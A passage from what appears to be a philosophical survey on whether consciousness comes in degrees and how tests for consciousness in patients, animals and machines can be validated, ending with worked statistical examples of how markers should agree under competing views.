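In a later letter, *Multiple Factors and Multiple Mechanisms Determine the Quality of Conscious Experiences* (2018), they repeated that experiences come in degrees and that several factors determine the degree. They also accepted a suggestion from two critics, Anzulewicz and Wierzchoń, that processes other than attention may play a part.

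Bayne, Hohwy and Owen (2016) answered Fazekas and Overgaard's reply in *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard*. They disagree about whether awareness of something one perceives comes in degrees. Fazekas and Overgaard would say that a person who sees a faint word is less aware of it, while someone who rejects degrees can say that the person is fully aware of a word that looks faint. Both descriptions fit everything the viewer is likely to tell an experimenter.

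Fazekas and Overgaard are right that having several dimensions does not rule out degrees, since a thing can vary by degrees along each dimension. But their reply does not help rank the dreamer against the sedated patient. It also does not answer the argument from points of view unless a fainter or more fragmented experience involves less of a point of view, which they would need to show separately.

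### Jonkisz and colleagues' four dimensions

Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder developed a fuller scheme in *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness*. They sympathise with the multidimensional approach of Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, but think that it makes the question of degrees more interesting, because one can now ask what is graded along each dimension. They answer as follows:

- **Phenomenal:** the quality of an experience, meaning how vivid, sharp, clear or detailed it is.
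- **Semantic:** how abstract the awareness is. Being aware of a face is less abstract than being aware that one is seeing a face.
- **Physiological:** the complexity of the bodily processes that produce the experience.
- **Functional:** how useful the conscious information is for the creature's actions.

Jonkisz and colleagues illustrate the semantic dimension with a well-known experiment in which volunteers watch people playing basketball while someone in a gorilla costume walks through the game. Suppose an experimenter asks a viewer to say when a gorilla appears, and the viewer does. The viewer must have seen something and been aware of what it was. They add that the viewer must even have been aware of this awareness to report it.

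The same dimension applies to the questions researchers ask about experience. Volunteers who rate how clearly they saw a face have to be aware of the quality of their experience, while those who rate how confident they are that they saw it have to be aware of their confidence in that experience, which Jonkisz and colleagues regard as more abstract. Two scales that both count as measures of awareness may therefore require awareness of somewhat different things.

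The scheme lets a creature rank high on one dimension and low on another, but the four dimensions do not all seem to be dimensions of the same thing. The physiological one describes what produces consciousness, and a more complicated cause need not have a greater effect. If two people had exactly the same experiences but one person's brain used more complex activity to produce them, it would be odd to call that person more conscious in any respect. Complexity might still be a useful marker, but researchers would have to show that it goes with something in the experience. Jonkisz and colleagues themselves have doubts about the semantic dimension, because it is unclear whether recognising what an object is should count as more abstract awareness or as awareness of a more abstract thing.

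They also set aside whether consciousness is graded or all-or-nothing, and ask only in what sense it *might* be graded. Jonkisz (2021), in *Consciousness, Subjectivity, and Gradedness*, says more about what separates conscious from unconscious processing. He thinks that an organism holds a great deal of information from its own unique perspective, much of it unconsciously, and that the information most likely to become conscious is the most useful for action at that moment. Usefulness comes in degrees, but being the most useful can be all-or-nothing, just as runners differ by degrees in speed but only one wins. On a theory like this, consciousness could therefore depend on something graded while a definite line still separated conscious information from the rest.

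### Lee: when is more of something more consciousness?

All these proposals identify something about experience that varies by degrees, but that isn't enough to make consciousness itself a matter of degree. Lee's example is quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Quarks differ in electric charge, but no quark is more of a quark than another.

One experience can be more conscious than another only if some quantity belongs to being conscious itself, and not just to the things that are conscious. A wet towel is not wetter than another just because it is bigger, but it is wetter than a towel of the same size that holds less water, because being wet consists in holding water. Degrees of consciousness would likewise require a quantity of something that being conscious consists in having. A quantity that merely accompanied consciousness would not be enough. If all conscious animals,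 and no others, had a certain hormone in their blood, having twice as much of it would not make an animal twice as conscious.

Lee argues that the best-known objections to degrees of consciousness fail and that most theories of consciousness imply degrees. But he thinks that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory is correct, and the correct one might be an exception. He therefore does not claim to have shown that it does, or that humans are more conscious than octopuses.

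The claim about most theories is the easiest part to dispute, because many theories can be read in two ways. One theory says that a stimulus becomes conscious when the brain shares information about it widely. This could mean that the more widely the brain shares the information, the more conscious the state is. It could also mean that a state is conscious once sharing reaches the threshold for ignition, just as a student passes an exam by reaching the pass mark. If the pass mark is 50, a student with 80 marks has done better than a student with 55 but has not passed more. Similarly, spreading the information further might give the person more to say about the stimulus without making the experience any more conscious. Someone who thinks that consciousness has no degrees could accept Lee's distinction and still read the theories in this second way.

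Lopez reports that Lee also distinguishes having degrees from being continuous. Hue is continuous, since one colour can shade smoothly into another, but blue does not have more hue than green. The number of prime factors has degrees but isn't continuous. Twelve has more prime factors than seven, but no number has two and a half of them. Experience might therefore change smoothly in kind without any increase in consciousness, and consciousness might increase in jumps. Lopez accepts the distinction in general but suspects that degrees and continuity go together for consciousness.

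Some philosophers think it is a misuse of language to ask whether one creature or state is more conscious than another. They accept "there is something it is like to be an octopus" but think "there is more something it is like to be a human being" makes no sense. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, defend the question by arguing that "conscious", in the phenomenal sense, is sometimes a minimal-standard gradable adjective, like "wet" or "bent". A rod is bent if it has any bend at all, and it can be more bent than another rod. "Tall" is different, because having some height does not make a person tall.

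If "conscious" works like "bent", then any amount of consciousness above zero is enough to make a creature conscious, and some creatures can have more of it than others. Believers in a sharp boundary can accept this, since the boundary would lie between no consciousness and some. But the way people use the word can show only that it makes sense to ask whether one creature is more conscious than another, not that any creature is. The phrase "more conscious" could make sense even if every conscious creature had exactly the same amount of consciousness.

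The answer could also matter for ethics. *Does sentience come in degrees?* (Lee, 2020) is a commentary on an article about the place of invertebrates in ethics. If a bee were less conscious than a dog, someone might argue that the bee's interests counted for less. That conclusion would need further argument, since a less conscious creature might still suffer badly.

### From degrees of attention to degrees of consciousness

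If Lee is right, we may not know whether consciousness comes in degrees until we have the correct theory of it. Lopez tries to make progress sooner by looking for something that consciousness requires whichever theory turns out to be true, and asking whether that comes in degrees. She proposes attention. People can give a conversation more or less attention, and psychologists routinely compare conditions of greater and lesser attention. If consciousness requires attention and attention comes in degrees, perhaps consciousness does too.

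Lopez recognises that this argument, like the argument from points of view, is not valid as it stands. She therefore wants to show that attention is part of what makes an experience conscious, not just one of its causes. She does not say that attention and consciousness are identical, because some experiments suggest that people can attend to things unconsciously. Some philosophers, such as Ned Block, also doubt that consciousness always requires attention.

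Part of her evidence comes from the attentional blink. Volunteers watch a rapid stream of images for two targets and often miss the second if it comes soon after the first, apparently because the first is still taking up their attention. Longer gaps leave more attention for the second target. (However, people tend to see the second target well if it comes immediately after the first.) In a 2022 experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues, volunteers rated how well they had seen the second target on a four-point scale. Low ratings were more common after short gaps and high ratings after longer ones, with responses spread over the whole scale.

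So reported awareness rose with the attention available, but Lopez points out two problems with interpreting this. A longer gap might just make the target easier to see, in which case we would learn little about attention from the experiment. And a rating of "slight impression" could mean either slight awareness of the target or full awareness of a faint one, the same question that divides Fazekas and Overgaard from their critics. Lopez still thinks the results give her view "moderate support". She adds that attention affects almost every dimension of consciousness that researchers recognise, and she rejects the objection that it changes only the features of an experience and not how conscious the experience is.

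Even if attention comes in degrees and is part of what makes an experience conscious, consciousness itself might not come in degrees. Votes are part of what makes up an election victory, but a candidate with 70% of the vote is no more elected than one with 51%. Similarly, enough attention might help make an experience conscious, and any more might only make it sharper or richer. Lopez would need to show that more attention makes an experience more conscious, as more water makes a cloth wetter. To do so, she would probably have to say a good deal about what consciousness is, which is the question she hoped to postpone.

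### Which views fit together

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen's two claims are consistent. A town is either in France or not, and the towns in France differ in latitude, longitude and altitude without any of them being more in France than the others. In the same way, there could be a sharp boundary between having experiences and having none, even if conscious creatures differ in many ways. Finding a large variety of global states is therefore no reason to doubt the boundary. Nor would a sudden start to consciousness show that all conscious creatures were in the same condition.

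Other combinations are consistent too. Consciousness could have a sharp boundary and come in degrees beyond it, as on the "luminous penny" view. It could also come in degrees along several dimensions, leaving some pairs of creatures that nobody can rank. This may be the right way to think about differences between animal species.

If dreaming and light sedation have no correct ranking, then global states cannot all be placed on a single scale. And if being conscious is just having a point of view, and points of view don't come in degrees, then no creature is more conscious than another, even if its experiences are much richer.

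Researchers do not agree on how many dimensions consciousness has, or on whether any one way of combining them is best. Jonkisz and colleagues say it is unclear whether only the contents of experience are graded or global states are too. Even if the argument from points of view succeeds, it does not establish which animals or patients have a point of view.

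## Why would anyone expect the markers to agree?

Researchers need tests they have reason to trust to find out which animals and patients have a point of view. Where consciousness is in doubt, nobody can independently check a test's results, so in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) propose checking the tests against one another.

If consciousness is a single real property with many effects, its markers should tend to occur together, and researchers can look for the ones that do.

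### Checking a test without an answer key

There are simpler ways to defend a test, but each has a serious weakness. One is to argue that the new test detects a familiar sign in a new place. Doctors already count a patient who squeezes a hand on request as conscious, so perhaps they should also count a patient who imagines playing tennis on request. This argument assumes that the familiar sign is reliable, and it doesn't help with creatures that can't follow requests.

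Another approach is to treat everyday markers, such as speech and deliberate action, as a gold standard and check whether the new test matches them. Bayne and Shea (2020), in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, object that newborn babies and vegetative patients cannot report anything, so the standard fails in the cases where doctors most need it. The standard may also be wrong, and a new test judged by it could never correct it. After surgery to cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, people usually deny seeing things shown on their left but spontaneously use what they were shown to guide their actions. Bayne and Shea take this as a sign that these people consciously see things they cannot report.

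A theory of consciousness could also justify using a marker. Global workspace theorists defend the P3b, a brain wave that begins about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, because it fits their theory. But Bayne and colleagues note that researchers take at least 22 theories seriously, and anyone who rejects a theory can reject the test based on it. The justification may also be circular, because researchers need tests of consciousness to find out whether a theory is true.

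Finally, researchers could study something easier to measure than consciousness. In 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider proposed asking how widely a system shares information and how well it monitors itself, instead of whether it is conscious. Bayne and Shea reply that this changes the subject unless someone first shows that these abilities account for everything we meant by "consciousness".

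### Hepatitis C before anyone had found the virus

In 2010 Shea and Bayne suggested treating phenomenal consciousness as a natural kind, a group whose members share an underlying nature. Dirt is not a natural kind because it has no hidden nature, so anything that looked and behaved exactly like dirt would be dirt. Hepatitis C does have a hidden nature, and doctors knew a good deal about the disease before they knew what it was.

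Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an examination of the abdomen. They noticed two varieties, one that spread in outbreaks and another that took longer to appear and was later linked to blood transfusions. Researchers traced these to different viruses, A and B. Some blood-borne cases were caused by neither virus and became known as "non-A, non-B" hepatitis. Researchers identified the virus responsible, hepatitis C, in 1989. Until then, doctors had relied on tests of liver inflammation, the patient's history and the exclusion of other causes to diagnose the disease and guide treatment. None of these was decisive, but together they were good evidence of an underlying disease. Doctors can now test for the virus's genetic material and use the result to correct a diagnosis based on symptoms.

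The method for consciousness has the same steps:

1. Collect many possible markers, including reports, deliberate actions, kinds of learning and brain signals.
2. Check whether they form what Shea and Bayne call a "nomological cluster". The markers must occur together more often than chance would predict, given what researchers already know, and observing some of them must give good reason to expect the others.
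3. Look for a property that explains why they occur together.
4. Use that property to find new markers and to correct the old ones.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 patients pass one test and 50 pass another. If the tests were unrelated, about 20 patients would pass both. If 32 pass both, the tests are clearly associated, and a patient who passes the first has an 80% chance of passing the second. The tests still conflict for the 26 patients who pass one but not the other. Shea and Bayne would accept this, because they say that an inference from one test to another can always go wrong, so the tests need only be associated and need not agree perfectly.

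One of their candidate markers is a kind of learning. A researcher sounds a tone and blows a puff of air at a person's eye, until the person blinks at the tone. People can learn this without noticing the connection if the puff comes while the tone is still sounding, but they seem to need to be aware of it if the puff comes shortly after the tone has stopped. If a vegetative patient learned the second version, that would be some evidence that the patient was conscious, and the evidence would be stronger if patients who learned it also tended to pass other tests.

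A test is harder to interpret when it has not been shown to fit the cluster. Shea and Bayne discuss an experiment in which Caroline Schnakers and colleagues asked brain-injured patients to count how often they heard their own name. In a group of fourteen minimally conscious patients, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, the brain responded more strongly during counting than during passive listening. A group of eight vegetative patients showed no such difference. Shea and Bayne would count this result as evidence that the eight were unconscious only if the test correlated with other tests of consciousness in a range of circumstances.

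### Starting with people who can report

The 2010 proposal left open how to extend a cluster from healthy adults to patients, babies and animals. Bayne and colleagues call their answer the iterative natural kind strategy. Researchers begin with healthy adults, whose reports they can use, and place more confidence in the tests that correlate with one another. They provisionally keep that confidence when they turn to a similar group, such as sedated people or brain-injured patients. In the new group they measure the correlations again and may add tests that were of no use with healthy adults. They then revise their confidence in each test, for both the new group and healthy adults, before moving on to a group that is less like us.

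In their hypothetical example, researchers give four established tests and a new one to three nearby groups. The new test doesn't correlate with the others in any group. One established test correlates with the other three in only one group. Researchers would presumably trust that established test less, even in healthy adults, where it had seemed to work well.

The strategy assumes that if two tests "do indeed probe consciousness", then "their results ought to agree". Agreement is informative because different tests tend to go wrong for different reasons. A bedside examination may miss a conscious patient who is paralysed, while a scan may miss one who falls asleep in the scanner. If both tests give the same answer in many patients, a shared mistake is less likely.

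The premise is too strong if it means that results should always agree. Good tests can conflict if their sensitivities differ, and Bayne and colleagues discuss how to handle a person who passes one test and fails another. The premise is more plausible if it means only that results should be associated, which is all the 2010 method required.

When a test for consciousness conflicts with our opinion about who is conscious, it may be unclear which to revise. Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, imagine a houseplant that passes several tests. Its owner might conclude that the plant is conscious or that the tests are worthless. Negro and Mudrik suggest relying on intuition only in obvious cases, such as healthy adults and shoes. A test that counted shoes as conscious would be bad, but a surprising result in a less obvious case would not be enough to reject a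 test.

### Should researchers begin with animals?

Which groups count as "nearby" depends on what we compare. A newborn is much closer than an octopus to a human adult in ancestry, but perhaps not in abilities. In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch (2024) argued that the search should include a wide range of animals from the first phase. Researchers need many tests and varied subjects to find out which markers occur together, and animals provide both. Scientists have already studied animals' learning, decision-making, planning, self-monitoring and dream-like sleep. Birch has also suggested that conscious perception makes a group of abilities easier, which would give researchers a particular cluster to look for.

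Brown and colleagues complained that the 2024 article left out nearly all of these tests. They also thought its chart of which tests suit which groups implied that researchers should study coma patients and artificial intelligence before most animals, which they called "a massive misstep". Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, replied that the chart showed where each test could be used, not the order in which to study the groups. They had already listed our close animal relatives among the nearby groups.

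They still insisted on starting with human adults. Researchers link rapid eye movement sleep to experience, for example, only because people woken from it have described their dreams. They also asked which animals Brown and colleagues would start with, and whether these would include placozoans, tiny flat animals without a nervous system.

The two sides want different things from their starting point. A large survey of animals might show more clearly than a hospital study which abilities occur together. But to show that those abilities have anything to do with experience, researchers also need a link to people who can say what they experienced. Neither letter rules out establishing that link in humans while looking for the cluster of abilities in many species.

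### Is there a usable cluster outside humans?

Even a clear cluster of markers in humans might be of little use for judging other creatures. A brain signal that tracks consciousness in people may not exist in an octopus, whose nervous system is organised differently. An ability that humans can exercise only consciously may work without consciousness in another creature.

Bayne and Shea answer that it depends on what researchers find behind the cluster. Nitrogen is a gas in everyday life, but once chemists understood what it is, they could see that it doesn't have to be a gas and becomes a liquid when cold enough. Similarly, researchers might discover that a certain kind of neuron matters in mammals only because it helps the brain process information in a particular way. They could then look for the same processing in birds or computers. If the property behind the cluster belonged only to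 living things, the method would leave open whether a machine could be conscious in some other way. Bayne and Shea admit that researchers may never learn enough to separate the general markers from those specific to mammals.

Negro and Mudrik think that extending the method also requires an argument by analogy, like the one scientists used when they inferred that sound waves exist because sound behaves in some ways like waves in water. They think researchers should attribute consciousness to an unfamiliar creature only if its abilities are related to one another as ours are, and if those abilities either explain consciousness in us or are explained by it. How similar the two patterns must be is an open question. Negro and Mudrik also want to combine the results of many tests into a probability that the creature is conscious. They warn that a probability of 0.6 would describe our uncertainty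 and would not mean that the creature was 60% conscious.

The preprint *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* raises the more basic question of whether any group of properties occurs together across humans, animals and artificial systems consistently enough to support predictions from one to another. Researchers studying humans can rely on shared assumptions about which properties occur together, but those assumptions may fail for a system with a different body, internal organisation and way of learning. The preprint proposes a statistical model that treats consciousness as a hidden variable. Researchers using the model would state how similar two systems are, and in which respects, before using evidence about one to revise their view of the other. This could make it easier to see which assumption an inference depends on, but it would not guarantee that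 the properties form a cluster. If they don't form one outside humans, a conflict between tests in a machine may be very weak evidence about whether the machine is conscious.

### What else could make markers occur together?

Shoe size, reading ability and running speed tend to rise together among schoolchildren because all three increase with age. Similarly, markers of consciousness might occur together because of something other than consciousness.

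Two markers might agree only because both require a person to be awake. When healthy people hear a sentence with an ambiguous word, such as one that could be "creek" or "creak", the language areas of their brains become more active. Even moderate sedation abolishes this effect. If it also abolished ignition, the two markers would appear to belong together, even if they shared only a dependence on wakefulness. Shea and Bayne say that researchers must separate the effects of wakefulness from those of consciousness. Dreams offer one way to do so, since dreamers are conscious but asleep. Shea and Bayne also suggest testing people with epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease who are clearly still conscious, to see which markers disappear anyway.

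Brown and colleagues raise the same worry about tests designed for hospitals, which may detect coma, sleep or wakefulness rather than experience itself. They think the remedy is to keep investigating which results go together and why. This works only if consciousness and whatever else the tests might be detecting sometimes occur without each other. If people always paid attention to what they were conscious of, and never to anything else, we could not use correlations to tell markers of attention from markers of consciousness.

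Reportability is a harder case, because researchers choose their first markers by asking people what they experience. A critic could say that every later marker is only a sign that someone can report, and so can't be evidence of an experience that nobody could report. Shea and Bayne reply that this would be right if consciousness were reportable by definition. But if one underlying property explains the whole cluster, then report is one of its effects, and other markers can be direct evidence of the same property. Similarly, doctors who first found a virus through jaundice can later find it in people who never had jaundice.

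Taylor (2022), in *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness*, argues that this reply may not work if there is more than one underlying property. He considers whether people can be conscious of something without cognitively accessing it, which means making the information available for uses such as speech and voluntary action. Global workspace theory implies that they cannot, but recurrent processing theory implies that they can, because on that theory feedback within the brain's sensory areas is enough for conscious perception.

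Suppose researchers find two properties behind the markers, and only one of them is correlated with access. Nicholas Shea would take the other property to be consciousness, since it reliably produces some of the markers. Ian Phillips suggests that this property could equally be a preliminary stage, in which information might become conscious but is not yet conscious. The correlations would be the same on either interpretation.

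Taylor adds that researchers may have left real markers off their list. In one experiment, volunteers briefly see a word such as HOSPITAL and must then complete HOS– with any *other* word. Researchers usually assume that people who answer "hospital" anyway did not consciously see it. But these people may have seen the word and not trusted what they saw. There is evidence that people avoid the word more often if offered money. Some wrong answers could therefore be effects of conscious perception.

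If only one property lies behind consciousness, researchers can correct such a mistake, because studying the property behind the markers they accepted would show that it also produces the markers they rejected. But if consciousness involves two properties, and the rejected markers come from the one researchers have overlooked, studying the other will not reveal the error. Taylor does not claim that there really are two properties, but his hypothetical scenario shows that researchers who begin with report might end up with good tests for the experiences people can access and no way of noticing any others.

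### Is consciousness a natural kind at all?

Some philosophers, including Patricia Churchland and Elizabeth Irvine, have argued that no natural kind corresponds to the word "consciousness". If they are right, we have no reason to expect its markers to cluster. Bayne and Shea agree that the method would then fail, but they think nobody can know in advance whether consciousness is a natural kind. Scientists have often discovered that one word covered two things. Before the chemist Joseph Black, for example, they did not clearly distinguish heat from temperature. If consciousness also needs to be divided, the pattern of its markers might show how, as happened with the varieties of hepatitis. Shea and Bayne had earlier said that a narrower category, such as visual experience, could be a natural kind even if consciousness as a whole were not.

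Phillips worries instead that teams that start with different markers could end up with different clusters, because researchers disagree from the beginning about how to measure consciousness. Bayne and Shea reply that most researchers accept a common core of markers, which includes speech, deliberate action and the memory of events. They also compare a natural kind to an attractor, since teams that start with different markers may converge on the same property as they add more. They concede that the teams might not converge, and that one could find the equivalent of hepatitis A and another the equivalent of hepatitis B.

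Peter Carruthers objects that people use words for experiences to pick out how the experiences feel, not what underlies the feeling. By contrast, people used "water" for the underlying substance long before they knew any chemistry. Bayne and Shea answer that the feeling might itself be a natural kind, whatever people intend when they talk about it. Even a dualist, who thinks experience isn't physical, can use the method if experience always accompanies the same physical property.

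A natural property can also be real and have few markers. Positive charge belongs to subatomic particles and to the sun, which have little else in common. Shea and Bayne acknowledge that if consciousness supports as few predictions as positive charge does, researchers will struggle to find a cluster. A failure to find one would therefore be weak evidence that consciousness is not a real property.

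### Thermometers agree too

A cluster of markers can have something graded behind it. The comparison with hepatitis might suggest otherwise, since a person either carries the virus or does not, but Bayne and colleagues also compare their method to the history of the thermometer, and temperature comes in degrees. People first judged heat by touch, and these judgements guided the development of thermometers, which can now correct them. A cellar that stays at nearly the same temperature all year feels cool in summer and warm in winter, but the thermometer reading hardly changes. Touch and thermometers still usually agree, for example that boiling water is hotter than ice.

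Thermometers that work in different ways still agree with one another. One may depend on the expansion of mercury and another on the electrical resistance of a metal, but they give almost the same reading for a cup of tea. They agree because they both respond to temperature, which is a graded property.

The natural kind method allows for consciousness to be graded. Shea and Bayne point out that scientists have no trouble studying mass, which is graded, and that a graded property can support more precise predictions if scientists can measure it. Bayne and Shea add that natural kinds can have borderline cases. A case is borderline when the process that normally produces the markers is only partly at work, regardless of how many markers are visible. A creature could be clearly conscious even if something hid most of its markers, as when paralysis prevents a patient from speaking and moving.

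If markers of consciousness agreed as closely as thermometers do, their agreement would be good evidence that they depend on one underlying property. It would not show whether that property is all-or-nothing, like carrying a virus, or graded, like temperature.

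## How closely should markers agree under each view?

To use conflicts between markers as evidence about the structure of consciousness, we need to know how much conflict to expect on each view.

Each view predicts a particular amount of agreement only after we add two assumptions. The first is a structure for consciousness, such as two separate groups or a single scale. The second is a link between consciousness and each marker, which specifies how often conscious and unconscious creatures show that marker.

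How closely markers agree depends as much on how they are linked to consciousness as on whether consciousness is graded. Suppose that everyone is either conscious or not, and that half of the people in a study are conscious. Two tests each pass 60% of the conscious people and 40% of the unconscious ones, and their errors are independent. Their results will conflict for 48% of people, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. So consciousness could be all-or-nothing even if its markers agreed little more often than chance. A graded property, on the other hand, can produce perfect agreement if two tests respond at exactly the same point on the scale.

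Some real markers are only weakly linked to consciousness. *Measuring consciousness* (Seth, Dienes and colleagues, 2008) discusses gamma synchrony, in which many neurons fire together in a rhythm of 30 to 70 cycles a second. Some researchers have proposed it as a basis of consciousness, but it can be as strong in dreamless sleep as in vividly dreaming sleep, and it can stay high under anaesthesia. Such a marker would conflict with better ones whether consciousness is all-or-nothing or graded.

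People also disagree about what the links are, because they hold different theories. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain, can often guess correctly about things they say they cannot see. If telling stimuli apart is enough for consciousness, these patients see consciously and their reports are wrong. If consciousness requires awareness of one's own mental states, their reports are right and correct guessing is a poor marker.

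The numbers in the following examples are invented to show what each view would predict under simple assumptions.

### Two groups and two imperfect tests

The simplest model of the all-or-nothing view has two groups, conscious and unconscious. Suppose there are 1,000 people, half of them conscious. Test 1 has a sensitivity of 80% and test 2 has a sensitivity of 70%. Both have a specificity of 90%, so each wrongly classifies 10% of the unconscious people as conscious.

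The model also assumes that the tests do not tend to go wrong for the same people. A conscious person who fails test 1 is no more likely than any other conscious person to fail test 2, and mistakes about unconscious people are likewise unrelated. This assumption, called local independence, means that 56% of the conscious people pass both tests, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The other combinations follow in the same way.

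| | Pass both | Pass only test 1 | Pass only test 2 | Fail both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 conscious people | 280 | 120 | 70 | 30 |
| 500 unconscious people | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |
| All 1,000 | 285 | 165 | 115 | 435 |

The tests conflict for 280 people, or 28%. Of everyone tested, 16.5% pass only test 1 and 11.5% pass only test 2.

The tests are still associated. Test 1 passes 45% of all the people and test 2 passes 40%, so if the tests were unrelated, 18% would pass both. In fact 28.5% do. The difference, 10.5 percentage points or 0.105, is the covariance of the two tests. Under local independence it always equals

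cov(T1, T2) = p(1 − p) × (s₁ − f₁) × (s₂ − f₂)

Here p is the share of people who are conscious, s is a test's pass rate among conscious people, and f is its pass rate among unconscious people. In the example, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.105.

A covariance is hard to interpret because its possible size depends on the pass rates. Researchers usually convert it into a correlation, which is 1 when two tests always agree and 0 when one result doesn't help predict the other. For pass–fail tests, we multiply the pass and fail rates of both tests together, then divide the covariance by the square root of the result. The square root of 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.40 × 0.60 is about 0.244, so the correlation is 0.43.

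Most researchers would be glad to have tests this accurate. Yet the tests conflict for more than a quarter of people, even though the model has no degrees of consciousness or borderline cases.

Under the formula, a test that conscious and unconscious people pass equally often has zero covariance with every other test, however accurate the others are, because its s − f is zero.

### The correlation depends on who takes the tests

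The term p(1 − p) is largest when half the people are conscious, and it shrinks as the split becomes more uneven. Suppose a rehabilitation unit admits mainly patients who have already shown some sign of awareness, so that 95% are conscious. With the same two tests, the correlation falls from 0.43 to 0.10. If every patient is conscious, the correlation falls to zero, although the two tests still give conflicting results for 38% of patients.

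| Share of people who are conscious | Correlation | Conflicting results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 28% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 37% |
| 100% | 0 | 38% |

The tests are equally accurate in all three rows, so two hospitals could correctly report very different correlations because they admit different patients.

This matters for the natural kind method because it starts with healthy adults, who all belong to the conscious group when awake. In this model, tests of whether a person is conscious at all would not correlate among them, even if the tests were good. To find the correlation, researchers would have to test some of the same adults while they were unconscious, for example under deep anaesthesia.

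Researchers can also make agreement look better than it is by choosing easy cases. If a study compares alert volunteers with deeply anaesthetised ones, almost any two sensible tests will agree. The same tests may agree much less on patients who open their eyes but don't respond, and doctors need the tests for patients like these.

### Tests that fail together

Local independence is a strong assumption. Suppose both tests use spoken instructions and a fifth of the conscious patients are deaf. The deaf patients fail both tests. All the other conscious patients pass test 1, and 87.5% of them pass test 2. The sensitivities are still 80% and 70%, and the results for the unconscious patients are unchanged.

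With half the patients conscious, the correlation rises from 0.43 to 0.72, and the share of patients for whom the tests conflict falls from 28% to 14%. The tests agree more often because they now miss the same people, although neither has become any better at detecting consciousness.

Without an independent way to tell who is conscious, the higher correlation would seem to be evidence that the tests work. Pairing a speech-based test with one that uses touch would be safer, though a patient's drowsiness could still distort both results.

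### One scale and two thresholds

Now suppose that consciousness comes in degrees from 0 to 1, and that the people in a study are spread evenly along the scale. This time the tests are never wrong. An easy test passes everyone above 0.3, and a hard test passes everyone above 0.7.

On the easy test, 70% of people pass, and on the hard test, 30% do. Everyone who passes the hard test also passes the easy one. The covariance is 0.30 − (0.70 × 0.30) = 0.09, so the correlation is 0.43.

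The correlation is the same as in the two-group example, to two decimal places. But more people get mixed results (40%), and all of them pass the easy test and fail the hard one. These conflicts involve no error, because someone at 0.5 is above the first threshold and below the second.

Agreement on a single scale depends on how far apart the thresholds are. If they were at 0.45 and 0.55, the correlation would rise to 0.82 and only 10% of people would get mixed results. Agreement also depends on who is in the sample. If a study left out everyone below 0.2, the correlation between the original two tests would fall from 0.43 to 0.29.

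The direction of conflicts is therefore more informative than their number. Seth and colleagues list conflicts between measures of whether people are conscious of particular information, and their table includes examples of both patterns. People often choose correctly between stimuli while claiming to know nothing about them. The table lists the opposite conflict, in which people report being conscious of something but fail the choice test, as impossible. On a single scale, choosing correctly would be the easy test and reporting the hard one.

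Reports also conflict with strategic control, a measure of whether people can use or avoid using a piece of information as instructed. Some people have controlled their use of knowledge about an artificial grammar while claiming to be guessing. Conversely, when people try to name the colour of a word's ink, they can report the word's meaning but can't stop themselves from rapidly using it. Two error-free tests of the same scale could not produce both results, so either at least one of the measures is sometimes wrong or they measure different things.

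A fixed order of failure does not show that consciousness has degrees, either. Anyone who can squeeze a hand three times on request can presumably squeeze it once, but some patients can manage only one squeeze. The two tests would disagree only in this direction even if every patient were fully conscious, because three squeezes take more strength and memory than one.

### Several dimensions

On the multidimensional view, test 1 might measure the range of a person's experiences, while test 2 measures how far the person can use them to act. Suppose these two things are completely independent and the thresholds stay at 0.3 and 0.7, so that the tests still pass 70% and 30% of people.

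The correlation is then zero, and 58% of people get mixed results, with 49% passing only test 1 and 9% passing only test 2. Both tests are again free of error, and each detects something that belongs to consciousness on this view. A researcher who expected all good tests to correlate would wrongly discard at least one of them.

The multidimensional view allows the dimensions to depend on each other. If brain injury usually reduced range and control together, the correlation could be anywhere up to 0.43, the highest possible with these pass rates. If the dimensions tended to trade off against each other, it would be negative. Because almost any single correlation fits the view, measuring just one is not a good test of it.

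Researchers would learn more from using several tests of each dimension. Two tests of range should agree with each other better than either agrees with a test of control. However, tests can also form clusters when they all measure a single scale. Two easy tests with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 have a correlation of 0.76, while tests with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 have a correlation of only 0.25, so the easy tests would form one cluster and the hard tests another. To support the multidimensional view, researchers would need to show that clusters depend on what the tests measure and not just on how hard they are to pass. They could do this by including an easy and a hard test of each dimension.

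### Borderline cases

If there are borderline cases of consciousness, we should expect markers to agree about the clear cases, but they may conflict about the rest. Suppose 40% of people are clearly conscious, 40% are clearly unconscious and 20% are borderline. Two tests each classify 95% of the clear cases correctly. In borderline cases, where there is no right answer, each test classifies half the people as conscious, independently of the other.

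The tests conflict for 9.5% of clear cases and half of borderline ones, or 17.6% of cases overall. Borderline cases make up only a fifth of all cases but more than half of those with conflicting results.

Someone who believes in a sharp line can explain the same numbers. Perhaps half of the patients with intermediate symptoms are conscious and half are not, and the tests don't work on them. Both views then predict exactly the same results. If conflicts between markers are concentrated in these patients, the cause may be that their consciousness is indeterminate or that they are hard to examine.

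Markers can agree even in borderline cases. If two tests both measured how widely a brain shared information and used the same threshold for a positive result, they would agree about everyone, including people for whom it was indeterminate whether the sharing was enough for consciousness.

The single-scale example fits three of the four views. Suppose its scale measures how widely a brain shares information. Someone who thinks consciousness has degrees can say that wider sharing makes a person more conscious. Someone who believes in borderline cases can say that it is indeterminate whether people between 0.3 and 0.7 are conscious, so the tests conflict in exactly those cases. Someone who believes in a sharp line can put it at 0.5. The easy test then passes all conscious people and 40% of unconscious people, while the hard test passes 60% of conscious people and no unconscious people. The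 two-group formula gives a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, the same as before.

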